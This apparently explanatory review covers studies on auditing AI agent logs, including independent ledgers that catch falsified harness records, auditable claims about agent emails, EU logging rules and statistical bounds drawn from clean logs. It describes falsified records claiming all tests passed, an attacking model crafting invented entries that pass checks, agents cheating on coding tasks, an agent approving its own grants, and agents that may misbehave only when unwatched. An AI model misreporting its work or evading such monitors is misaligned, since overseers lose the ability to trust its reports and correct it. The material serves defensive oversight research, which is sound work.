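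Claude Sonnet 5 scored each framework in three separate passes and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A DeepSeek model repeated the exercise and also found no framework that qualified. The two models disagreed on only one of the sixteen frameworks, aider, which DeepSeek gave partial credit. People who judged that verdict again without seeing the models' scores agreed with Claude that aider deserved none. On 33 verdicts about other properties, two annotators agreed with Claude on 26, slightly below the study's 80% minimum. Both models are still unlikely to have missed an independent log, since further passes rechecked the places where one might be. The sixteen include OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI but not Claude Code, whose source isn't public, so the result doesn't extend to closed products.

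### A valid seal on a false record

To test what adding a hash chain to a framework's record would achieve, Dai and colleagues modified aider so that it wrote false records while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a closing paragraph that the model had never produced, with the claim that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and every test had passed. A hash chain covered the record as aider wrote it, and the chain verified on all 28 runs.

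All 28 integrity checks had to succeed, because a chain only reveals changes made after an entry exists. The experiment is still a useful demonstration, since a reviewer might easily take 28 successful checks as evidence about the runs. Claude Sonnet 5 read the 14 records with the invented paragraph and quoted it as the agent's report every time.

Records can be wrong without sabotage. In the third-vendor runs, the model sent 412 tool calls to an unmodified SWE-agent, and 37 of them, spread across 19 of the 28 runs, were missing from the saved records. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of the missing calls because the model sent several at once, and 14 because they contained an argument it doesn't accept. The other two were unexplained. After each rejection, SWE-agent sent the model an error message and prompted it again, but saved neither the call nor the error message.

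At least 35 of the 37 missing calls therefore never ran, so the record mainly omitted attempts rather than effects. This hardly matters for a bug in somebody's code, but it matters for a containment argument because reviewers use refused attempts to learn what the agent would do if the gate failed. Comparing 365 unaltered records from all three sets of runs with the outside record revealed 33 that would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from one harness, SWE-agent.

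### How often readers notice an altered record

Dai and colleagues also tested whether a careful reader could spot a false record without outside help. They made 115 pairs of records from the primary runs, each pairing a clean copy with a copy that had one alteration. They deleted an entry in 46 pairs, rewrote one in 28 and invented one in 41. They kept fixing the script that made the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. In the main test, a reader saw one copy and judged whether it had been altered. Twenty human annotators did the same task. Each copy received three human verdicts, and the majority decided.

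| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged | Deletions flagged | Inventions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 41.7% | 83% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% | 22% | 80% |
| Human majority | 36.5% | 9.6% | 35% | 46% |

Gemini flagged 85.2% of the altered copies, which is less impressive given that it also flagged 41.7% of the clean ones. On the pairs with the smallest alterations, it flagged 97% of the altered copies and 83% of the clean ones, so it was flagging most copies whether or not they had been altered. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the records with a deletion and 20% of the clean ones, which is barely better than guessing.

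False alarms matter even more when alterations are rare. If 10 records in 1,000 were altered, a reader with Claude's rates would flag about 5 altered records and 51 unaltered ones. A panel with the human rates would flag about 4 altered records and 95 unaltered ones. These readers could help choose records for a closer look, but a safety case can't use the absence of a flag as evidence that a record is genuine.

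Two of the models also read the records that aider had falsified while running, this time judging whether each one was a faithful account. Claude called all 14 records with the invented paragraph unfaithful and named the paragraph each time. The paragraph described a test run, but the record contained no output from one. Claude did much worse on omissions, calling 7 of 14 such records unfaithful, compared with 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 records with an omission unfaithful, but it also called 11 of 14 honest ones unfaithful. Omissions may be harder to detect because the remaining entries can still be consistent with each other.

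### The second writer

A harness can't do much without calling the model and acting on its surroundings. Dai and colleagues therefore log both kinds of activity with programs the harness doesn't control. A proxy, which all traffic between the harness and the model passes through, logs every request and reply. A recorder logs every process that starts and every file that changes. Both write to a ledger outside the harness, with a hash chain and a timestamp from a public service. Another program copies the harness's own record as the harness writes it, so anyone can find a later edit by comparing the two copies.

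Finding entries that were false from the start takes a comparison of contents. The checks split the record and the ledger into units. A unit is one message from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output as the harness sent it to the model. Let *L* be the set of units in the ledger and *R* the set in the harness's record. There are two checks:

- The query finds *L* ∖ *R*, the units that are in the ledger but missing from the record. These are omissions.
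- The reverse check finds *R* ∖ *L*, the units that are in the record but not in the ledger. These are inventions, or new versions of units that somebody rewrote.

Suppose the ledger for the invoice assistant shows that the model asked to pay Harlow Paper €380, an unlisted account €900 and Brandt Electrical €120. The harness's record has the requests for €380 and €120, followed by a message from the assistant that the manager approved both payments. The query returns the missing €900 request and the reverse check returns the message about the manager, and neither requires judging whether anything looks suspicious.

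In practice, honest records also contain units that the ledger lacks. When a run ends, for instance, the harness may save the last tool output without sending it to the model, so that output never passes through the proxy. The reverse check therefore needs exemptions, which Dai and colleagues define by a unit's position and type, not by its wording. They drafted an exemption for messages containing certain standard phrases from aider, but dropped it because a dishonest harness could put those phrases in an invented entry.

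The mechanism takes about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format and the exemptions. The ledger needs about 1.08 times the storage of the records it checks, although the version in the study used 2.78 times because it kept every rewrite of each file. The proxy added about a millisecond per model call.

### How well the comparison works

| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
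|---|---|---|
| Aider writing falsely as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Edited copies of primary records | 98 of 115 | not a fair measure, since the checks could see the originals |
| Edited copies of second-driver records | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with later exemptions |
| Edited copies of third-vendor records | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The edited copies of the primary runs were the easiest of the three sets, because the experimenters had used those runs' records to write the rules. The checks still missed 17 alterations, 15 of them in SWE-agent's format, where only the query ran.

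The second-driver records were held out, so nobody had used them to write the rules, and the checks ran on one copy at a time, as an auditor would. The checks flagged 38 of 43 inventions, all 28 rewrites and 43 of 44 omissions. The false-alarm rate is harder to interpret because it depends on the exemptions. With the three kinds that Dai and colleagues had named beforehand, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. After they read the records and added more exemptions, it flagged one. Most of the 37 involved the unsent final output, which was already exempt for cline and needed an exemption for two more harnesses. The change is sensible, but an auditor with the original list would have suspected about a third of the honest records.

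For the third-vendor runs, the experimenters therefore fixed the rules and exemptions before the first run. The checks reported all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean records. The query reported missing tool calls in 15 of those 84, correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped those calls. It missed dropped calls in four other SWE-agent records. A rule that never flags anything would also have produced no false alarms, so the experimenters checked clean records against the ledger of a different task. The reverse check flagged all 199.

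The Hearsay study later ran cline and opencode under the same fixed rules. The reverse check flagged none of the 56 clean records, and the two checks reported 52 of 56 alterations. The figure of 52 depends on a correction made after the results were in. The scoring script chosen in advance couldn't properly read opencode's exported database and found only 3 of 8 omissions, while a version that decoded the export found all 8.

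These are strong results, and the third-vendor test deserves the most weight because nobody could adjust the rules to fit it. However, the edited copies only simulate false records from a harness, since they were altered after the run. Only the aider experiment used a harness that omitted or invented entries as it worked, and it covered one harness and two kinds of falsehood.

Giving the examiners the ledger achieved much less than having a program compare it with the record. In the primary runs, the rate at which they named the fault changed by at most about two percentage points. Witnessed passages rose as a share of their quotations, by 12 points for Claude and 5 for the other two. But the measure Dai and colleagues had chosen in advance, the share of corroborated passages, rose by 5 points for Claude and fell slightly for the others.

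### A harness that tries to get past the checks

In a harder test, Dai and colleagues gave an attacking language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger's contents. For each of 100 records, in two rounds of 50, they asked it to add one invented entry that would pass. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all of them passed, because the reverse check tests only whether the ledger contains the text. A falsified record could therefore repeat an earlier "the payment succeeded" after a payment that failed.

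A stricter version of the check lets each unit in the ledger account for only one unit in the record. After a repair between rounds, this version caught all 50 attempts in the second round, even though the attacker knew about the repair. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records that the original check had passed.

A harness can also give the same false information to both the model and the record. In 14 further runs, the experimenters modified mini-SWE-agent to turn a failing test result into a passing one before either the model or the record received it. The false result went to the model through the proxy, so the model side of the ledger contained it too. The change was detectable from the other side of the ledger, which had logged the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. The false result appeared in 11 of the 14 runs. A check on exit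 codes flagged all 11 and none of 14 unmodified runs.

The agent fixed the fault in 12 of the 14 runs anyway. In the other two, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported the fault as unfixed when it had only the harness's record, but wrongly reported it as fixed when it also had the ledger. Two runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they warn against treating everything in an outside log as independent, because a copy of a false statement is good evidence only that someone made the statement.

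### When both records are wrong

The comparison detects an error only where *L* and *R* differ. If a unit is missing from both, or false in both, it is in neither *L* ∖ *R* nor *R* ∖ *L*, so neither check reports it.

This could happen if somebody compromised the second writer. Dai and colleagues assume that the harness can't write to the ledger or reach the model except through the proxy. Nothing enforced this in the primary runs, where the harness had access to the database credentials needed to add entries in the second writer's name, although none of the five harnesses used them that way. In the third-vendor runs, the harness had separate credentials and no network route except the proxy, and no connection to anywhere else succeeded. That supports the assumption for those runs, but nobody tested what happens when an attacker takes over the proxy or the recorder. *Intrusion Detection for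 Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor agents at work, includes manipulated recording components among its threats. It also warns that distinct sources aren't necessarily independent. Two logs on one server with one administrator, for example, would not be independent.

The operator is another weak point, because whoever owns the ledger's database can delete or replace its contents. For the third-vendor runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. These copies serve the same purpose as an anchor, with the advantage that they include the full text as well as a digest. But for the later cline and opencode runs, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. A provider also has no record of which files changed or which programs ran.

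The checks can also miss some falsehoods even when the second writer works perfectly. The reverse check doesn't read the prompts in a record, so a harness could invent a prompt without this check catching it. If a harness changes the final tool output, that output can be compared only with the program's exit code in the ledger. One of the two alterations missed in the third-vendor runs was a change to the final tool output.

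Comparing records also doesn't show whether the agent's actions were acceptable. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) kept a signed record outside the agent's sandbox while models worked on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Fixed rules applied to that record caught 27 of 55 cheats, while a language model that read the record caught all 55. An operator would probably want a program to check that the record is accurate and a reader to judge what it contains.

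All of this evidence comes from short coding tasks, and the harnesses ran with automatic approvals. The study therefore didn't test whether a gate had logged its refusals correctly. It also didn't test effects that pass neither of the two points where the ledger is kept. *HANSARD* (2026), a design with outside witnesses at five points in an agent's operation, has the same limit. Its witnesses number the events on each channel, so an omission leaves a gap in the numbering, but the design has to assume that nothing important happens on channels without a witness. If the invoice assistant ran under a ledger like the one in Hearsay, the ledger could show that the assistant started a payment program and that the program reported success, but confirming that any money moved would still require checking with the bank.

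## Deciding a claim from records: the case of the March emails

A firm might say that a person approves every external email sent by its AI agent, which summarises documents and emails them to outsiders. An auditor checking this statement can compare the agent's log with a second record to find missing or invented entries, but still has to decide what a discrepancy means for the statement. Zhao and colleagues (2026) work through this example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, using records they constructed for teaching. No agent ran, so the example provides no measurements, but it shows clearly which record settles which question.

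### Making the statement checkable

The firm's statement doesn't specify a period, what counts as approval, or where an auditor should look. Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version; the actions and period the claim covers; the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to get from named writers; and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. The auditor and the firm agree on all four before anyone reads the records. The rewritten claim is that every email covered by the second row of this table met the policy in the first row.

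| Element | The March claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: an email with an attachment may leave the firm only under a grant that names its recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant beforehand. |
| What the claim covers | The agent's emails to outside addresses during March 2026, if they carried an attachment |
| Who writes which record | The agent writes the agent log, the authorization server writes the grant log, and the mail gateway writes the delivery log |
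| Decision rule | The three verdicts below |

The authorization server issues grants, which are permissions. Every external email has to pass through the mail gateway, which computes the hash of each attachment it delivers. Other teams at the firm run both servers.

The March claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it doesn't cover emails without attachments. It also lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. Zhao and colleagues defend this by arguing that approving every action separately may lead to automation bias, the habit of trusting whatever the machine proposes. But the March claim is stricter about what counts as approval, since clicking "confirm" in the agent's chat window isn't enough. An email could therefore break P-7 even though a person approved it in the ordinary sense.

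The method comes from assurance engagements, in which a practitioner checks a statement against set criteria. Before accepting one, the practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. Zhao and colleagues borrow that structure but leave out sampling, materiality and the auditor's own independence. Their rule has three verdicts:

- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
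- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every action the claim covers, and each of those actions met the policy.
- Undecidable: neither of these holds, and the auditor names the missing record.

Nian and colleagues had already proposed judging a single action as "comply" or "violate", or as undecidable if its record lacks a required field. A claim about a whole month also needs evidence that no action is missing from the records.

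### Five states of the evidence

Zhao and colleagues consider five states of the evidence, A to E. In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain, although the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer. The configuration is useful to someone reviewing the agent's scope, but it doesn't record what the agent sent, so the auditor can't decide the March claim from it.

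State B concerns email tx-19, sent on 4 March. The grant log shows that a person approved its recipient and attachment at 10:02:11. The agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged its delivery at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and a matching hash, which establishes that the approved document is the one that went out. This email met P-7, but the auditor still has to match every other delivery in March.

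In State C, the agent emails an attachment to a press address on 6 March. The log entry for this email, tx-23, contains a confirmation from the chat interface but names no grant. The gateway delivered the email. The grant log is complete for the whole period in which somebody could have issued a grant covering the email, and it contains none. The agent therefore sent the email without a grant, and tx-23 alone contradicts the March claim. Even so, the user may well have meant to send the email, and the verdict doesn't settle who is legally responsible.

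State D adds an email, tx-31, whose log entry lists no grant. The entry also lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs, and a storage migration destroyed the grant log for that hour. The lost part may have contained a grant, so this email is undecidable. If the migration had instead destroyed the log for an hour when somebody could have approved tx-23, that email would be undecidable and would no longer contradict the March claim.

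In State E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It records three external emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The grant log has no entry matching the fourth. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypasses its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The delivery log doesn't show who sent it, and settling that would require a record of which program sent each email. If the agent sent the fourth email and the grant log is complete, the email broke P-7, but if a person sent it, the March claim doesn't cover it.

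These verdicts give operators an incentive to lose logs, because losing the right one can turn "contradicted" into "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues tell auditors to report a lost log as a separate failure, but leave open whether a record with no evidence either way should ever count as a violation. In a safety case the operator gains little from losing a log, because the operator has to support the claim and an undecidable claim is unsupported. The incentive is stronger when someone else has to prove that the agent did something wrong.

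### The two-worlds argument

Zhao and colleagues also prove when support is impossible. In their model, the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log. It may leave actions out, but it never records an action it didn't take. Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's owner gave it.

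A world is one possible history of the month, including all its records. Let *r* be the records that the auditor reads, and *W*(*r*) the set of worlds in which those records would be exactly *r*. A decision rule is sound if it never returns a wrong "supported" or "contradicted":

- It returns "supported" only if the claim is true in every world in *W*(*r*).
- It returns "contradicted" only if the claim is false in every world in *W*(*r*).

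Lemma 1 follows immediately. If *W*(*r*) contains one world where the claim is true and another where it is false, a sound rule must return "undecidable". The records are the same in both worlds, so the rule gives the same answer in both. "Supported" would be wrong in one world and "contradicted" in the other.

Here are two such worlds. Emails *a* and *b* have valid grants, and *c* has none.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
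|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| Agent log | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* |
| Delivery log | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| March claim | true | false |

An auditor who reads only the agent log can't tell the worlds apart. The delivery log lets the auditor distinguish them, but its entry for *c* shows only that the email went out. The auditor also needs the grant log to conclude that *c* broke the policy.

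Under Proposition 1, a single exception is enough to contradict a claim if the records show an action that the claim covers and a complete grant log contains no grant for it. "Contradicted" is then correct in every world with those records. The action must have happened, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party never invents actions. It can't have had a grant, because a complete grant log would contain that grant.

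Three corollaries describe when "supported" is out of reach.

By the corollary on coverage, no sound rule ever returns "supported" if, in every world, the agent could have taken one more forbidden action without changing the independent records. In any world where the claim is true, the agent could have sent a forbidden email and left it out of its log. All the records would be the same but the claim would be false, so Lemma 1 applies.

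The corollary on authorization covers policies that require a person to approve each action together with the details that determine its effect. If the independent records don't show that approval for an action, the claim can't be supported, because the records could look the same if nobody had approved it. The claim also can't be supported if they omit one of the details. For example, if the grant log named the recipient but not the attachment's hash, the auditor couldn't tell whether the person had approved this document or a different one.

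Wherever the coverage corollary applies, signatures, hash chains and outside anchors for the agent's log can't justify "supported" either, because an email that the agent never logged doesn't change any of them. This is the corollary on completeness, and it is the general reason hash chains verified on all 28 falsified records in the Hearsay study.

### Why contradiction is easier than support

The March claim is that *every* email met P-7. If the gateway delivered 200 emails from the agent, a single one without a grant contradicts the claim. To support it, the auditor has to match all 200 with grants and establish that there were no others. Another 10,000 compliant entries in the agent's log wouldn't help, because the agent could have written the same entries while leaving an email out.

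The corollaries give only necessary conditions for support. Even with all three logs, the auditor needs separate evidence for mediation, because an attachment sent from a private webmail account would violate P-7 without appearing in the delivery log.

Treating the existence of a log as sufficient skips all this and can lead to claims the records don't support. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested that shortcut on 64 synthetic cases. The task in each case was to judge whether some records were good enough to answer questions about a particular decision by an agent, such as who authorised it. A checker that accepted any trace as sufficient overclaimed in 75% of cases, and one that accepted any ledger overclaimed in 50%. A checker that looked for each piece of required information never overclaimed, but its average accuracy was 56.25%, so it presumably rejected a lot of adequate evidence.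 The correct answers came from the same rules that generated the cases, so these percentages don't estimate how often auditors of real systems make this mistake.

Nobody has yet tested the March method itself. Zhao and colleagues suggest planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the evidence, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict. They would count false "contradicted" verdicts separately.

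### If the model's assumptions fail

Both kinds of verdict depend on the assumption that independent writers are accurate. An auditor could wrongly support the claim if the gateway misses a delivery, or wrongly contradict it if the authorization server loses a grant without anyone noticing. The server could also record an approval that no person gave. An agent that can operate its user's browser might approve its own grant from the user's signed-in account, and the record would look exactly like a genuine approval. An operator who relies on grants should therefore keep the agent out of the sessions where people approve them.

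Whether a writer is independent also depends on who is assessing the claim. The firm's own board could reasonably treat the gateway as independent of the team that runs the agent. A regulator who doubts the whole firm couldn't, because the firm's employees run the gateway and the authorization server and export the logs. For that regulator, all three records come from the audited party, so under the coverage corollary they can't support the claim. The regulator would need a record from outside the firm, such as delivery data from the recipients' email providers.

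The other assumption is that the audited party omits actions but never invents them. This is reasonable for deliberate deception, since a firm has little reason to invent violations by its own agent. But a language model may mistakenly report an action it never took. If the agent's log can contain invented actions, an entry doesn't prove that the action happened.

That would affect even tx-23. The gateway independently recorded the delivery, but it identified only the account, which a person might also have used. The only evidence that the agent sent tx-23 is the agent's own log entry. If that entry could have been invented, the records can't establish whether the agent sent tx-23, and they can't settle the March claim either. If the gateway recorded which program sent each email, the contradiction would no longer depend on the agent's log.

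The three corollaries still hold when these assumptions fail, because giving records more ways to be wrong only adds worlds to *W*(*r*). If the set already contained a world where the claim is true and one where it is false, it still does. So the model is least reliable when it gives a definite verdict, and an auditor should check its assumptions before announcing one.

### The verdicts and the five claims

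The same reasoning applies to the five claims of a containment argument.

| Claim | What could contradict it | What support from records would take |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | One effect, traced to the system, that is missing from a complete gate log | An outside record that no effect could have escaped |
| Enforcement | One released action that the policy in force forbade | An independent record of every release, with the details that determine its effect |
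| Protection | One change to the gate or log, traced to the system | Records can show that nothing changed, but not that the system couldn't have changed it |
| Scope | One permitted action or sequence with an unacceptable result | A definition of "acceptable", and a judgment about sequences that haven't happened yet |
| Continuity | One decision by a gate or policy that reviewers hadn't assessed | Reliable version identifiers for every decision |

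Records alone cannot establish a mediation claim, such as the claim that every payment passed the gate. The €250 payment on the bank's list contradicts that claim, provided the assistant made the payment and the gate's log is complete. But if the bank's list had matched the gate's log perfectly, the match would support the claim only if no payment could have escaped the bank's list, which is another mediation claim, about the bank. A third list would raise the same question, so the argument must eventually rest on something other than a log, such as evidence of who holds the credentials.

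Scope is the hardest of the five to settle from records. P-7 does not address whether an approved email is harmless. Zhao and colleagues also hold that such records cannot decide rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information".

Continuity is more promising because the evidence for it comes from matching identifiers. But in July 2026, a draft documentation standard from NIST, the US standards institute, covered only datasets and models and left whole systems for later. Zhao and colleagues point out that the draft has no defined field where an operator can record the version of an approval gate.

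### Article 12 and its dates

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. These are mainly systems for the sensitive uses listed in its Annex III, such as biometric identification, and certain systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. An ordinary invoice assistant probably wouldn't qualify. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires that high-risk systems "technically allow" the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. They must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation.

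Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one category of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input data produced a match, and who verified the result. The Article doesn't list any fields for other systems. It also doesn't specify who or what writes the log, or require the log to be complete or tamper-evident. A firm could therefore comply with Article 12 and still be unable to support the March claim.

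*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of system events aren't enough even for Article 12 when people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over roles, delegation and oversight, which such logs don't capture. More detailed logs would help investigators, but the coverage corollary still applies if the same software writes the extra detail.

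These duties don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, mainly because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, still gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

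The regulation did not change the wording of Article 12. It kept the Act's exemption for systems on the market before the start date and clarified that the exemption covers later units of the same type and model. A system loses the exemption if its design changes significantly, and providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are otherwise exempt. A new provision gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify where other product laws offer equivalent protection, so that duties including Article 12 can be limited there.

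### How long logs last

Once the rules apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to keep the logs those systems generate, if the logs are under their control, for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26(6) also sets a six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, according to *Record-Keeping*, unfinished compliance notes by the company BAUER GROUP.

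Six months may be too short for a claim like the one about March. If the firm deleted its logs after exactly six months, an auditor who arrived in October would find none from March. The duty covers logs that the AI system itself generates, and a mail gateway or authorization server may not count as part of that system. If they don't, a firm could keep the agent's log for as long as the law requires and delete the two records that could show whether the agent followed P-7.

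### The technical standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is drafting a standard for the identity and permissions of AI agents. Zhao and colleagues report that the September 2026 version includes the requirement "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". This requirement applies only to people who claim to implement the draft, which is a work in progress and is not legally binding.

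The draft does help with authorization: it says that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the authorization server. However, its seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the details that determine the action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields couldn't settle the March claim, even if it were complete and nobody had altered it. OWASP, a software security foundation, asks operators to log such details.

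Two logging standards were close to completion in September 2026. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had been at the final-draft stage since 28 August. The European one, prEN 18229-1, was "Under Approval" on 29 September. Zhao and colleagues had been unable to read either.

The European standard matters most for Article 12, because a provider who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the part of the Act that the standard covers. A standard carries this presumption once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the December bulletin of the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the Commission has now done this for the first time under the AI Act. But that standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, not logging. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for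 AI* (2026) reports a request on 27 November for more openness about how these standards are developed.

Zhao and colleagues want future guidance to require a named second writer for every class of consequential action, and regular comparison of the two records. They also want approvals tied to the exact details of the action. A second record of everybody's emails would create privacy problems, so they would limit it to the fields the decision rule needs. For P-7, those might be the sender, the recipient, the time and the attachment's hash, but not the email's text.

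## What a clean log says about future actions: a worked calculation

With enough independent records, an auditor can establish what an agent did in March, but a safety case also has to cover what it will do in April. An inability argument is about what could happen, which is usually inferred statistically because a log records only what did happen.

The deployment in this section is invented. A company's agent takes 5,000 actions a day through a gate. After 40 days the log contains 200,000 actions, and reviewers have found no violations. A violation is an action that took effect even though the policy forbade it.

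### From zero violations to a yearly bound

Let *p* be the probability that any one action is a violation. Let *d* be the probability that, if a violation occurs, the log records it and a reviewer notices it. Each action then produces a noticed violation with probability *pd*. If actions are independent, the probability of seeing none in *N* actions is (1 − *pd*)ᴺ. The 95% bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

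(1 − *pd*)ᴺ = 0.05  
*N* ln(1 − *pd*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *pd* is small, ln(1 − *pd*) is almost exactly −*pd*, so *p* is at most about 3/(*Nd*).

With *d* = 1, the 200,000 clean actions give an upper bound of about 1 violation in 67,000 actions. The agent takes 1,825,000 actions a year, so the bound is about 27 violations a year. If reviewers would notice only half of all violations, it rises to about 55. The true number may well be zero, but the record can't rule out these figures.

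| Clean period | Yearly bound, *d* = 1 | Yearly bound, *d* = 0.5 | Yearly bound, *d* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 27 | 55 | 273 |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 3 years | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Establishing a bound of one violation a year therefore takes about three years of clean operation, or 5.5 million actions. A busier agent would need just as long, because it accumulates clean actions faster but also has more chances each year to break a rule.

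There is no bound if *d* is zero, as it is when actions bypass a gate and the log is the gate's own. Even for recorded actions, *d* may be well below 1, because readers miss a lot. In the Hearsay study, human panels flagged only 36.5% of altered records.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this long would be clean less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, preferred a Bayesian calculation, which gives a probability for the event itself. If a system has run for time *t*₀ without failure, and an observer had no prior belief about its failure rate, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 40 clean days, the invented agent has a 50% chance of another 40 and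 about a 10% chance of a clean year. It would need 19 clean years to reach a 95% chance of one more.

Littlewood and Strigini considered systems such as civil aircraft, which were required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer with no prior belief would need to see a billion failure-free hours (over 100,000 years) to expect a median time to failure of a billion hours. To conclude that the median is a million hours after testing for only a thousand, someone essentially has to believe it before the test. An inability claim is even harder to support, because "cannot" means *p* = 0, and no finite *N* establishes that.

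### What has to stay the same

The calculation assumes that actions are independent, but violations may come in bursts. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent repeat one forbidden payment many times. If bursts average 100 violations, the clean log supports an upper bound of about 27 bursts a year, or roughly 2,700 violations.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) makes a similar correction with 456 runs of a customer-service agent for a phone company. The runs cover 114 tasks, each attempted four times, and the agent never broke one particular rule. If all 456 runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.66%. But four attempts at the same task probably resemble each other, and counting each task only once raises the bound to 2.6%.

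Conditions also have to stay the same. Huang treats a new model, prompt or set of tools as a new deployment, so *N* starts again from zero. A company that updated its model every six weeks would never get its bound below about 26 violations a year. It could argue that an update was too small to matter, but its safety case would then depend on that argument as well as the log. Repairs cause the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and the only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time afterwards.

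A new tool adds a kind of action that the log has no examples of. Even with the old tools, the average violation rate can be low while the rate for a rare kind of action is high. One of Huang's rules forbids restoring a phone line after the agent has seen that its contract has ended. That situation arose in only 32 of the 456 runs, and the agent broke the rule in 30 of those 32. So *N* should count only actions where the violation in question was possible. If 200 of the invented agent's actions were payments to new suppliers, the bound on the violation rate for those payments is about 1.5%.

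Suppose the agent breaks rules only when it expects nobody to find out. The 40-day record then shows how it behaves under close review, and *p* may rise once the reviewers relax. The value of *d* is also wrong, because reviewers might notice 90% of ordinary violations but almost none of this agent's, since it picks the ones that are hard to see. A larger *N* doesn't help with either problem. OpenAI reported signs that GPT‑6.2 Astra recognises evaluations, which makes this scenario hard to dismiss.

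### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

An assessor who doubts that tests are independent can include that doubt in the calculation. Salako and Zhao (2022) did so with conservative Bayesian inference in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, and the method computes the lowest confidence given by any prior distribution that fits those beliefs.

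Salako and Zhao use two parameters, the probability *x* that the system fails on any one demand and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. If outcomes are independent, the probability of *n* clean tests is (1 − *x*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *n* grows. If λ = 1, the probability is 1 − *x* for any number of tests. A system with *x* slightly above 1 in 10,000 would then pass a million tests with a probability of just under 99.99%.

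In Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that outcomes are positively correlated. As clean tests accumulate, confidence that the system fails at most once in 10,000 demands rises to a peak, then falls towards zero. They explain that clean tests might mean so little because, for example, the tests may be too easy or whatever checks the results may be missing failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a related 2022 paper, adds that such doubts can make operational testing futile when the other evidence is weak.

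A toy calculation, much simpler than their theorem, shows why confidence falls. Suppose the claim is that the invented agent commits at most two violations a year. Before reading the log, reviewers consider three possibilities:

- Low (90%): one violation per million actions, or about 1.8 a year.
- Visible (5%): one violation per 10,000 actions, all of which reviewers would notice.
- Hidden (5%): more than two violations a year, none of which ever shows up in the log.

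The last column of the table splits the 90% equally between "low" and a fourth possibility, that violations never happen.

| Clean actions | Confidence in the claim | Confidence if "never" is also possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 50,000 (10 days) | 94% | 95% |
| 200,000 (40 days) | 94% | 94% |
| 2,000,000 (400 days) | 71% | 91% |
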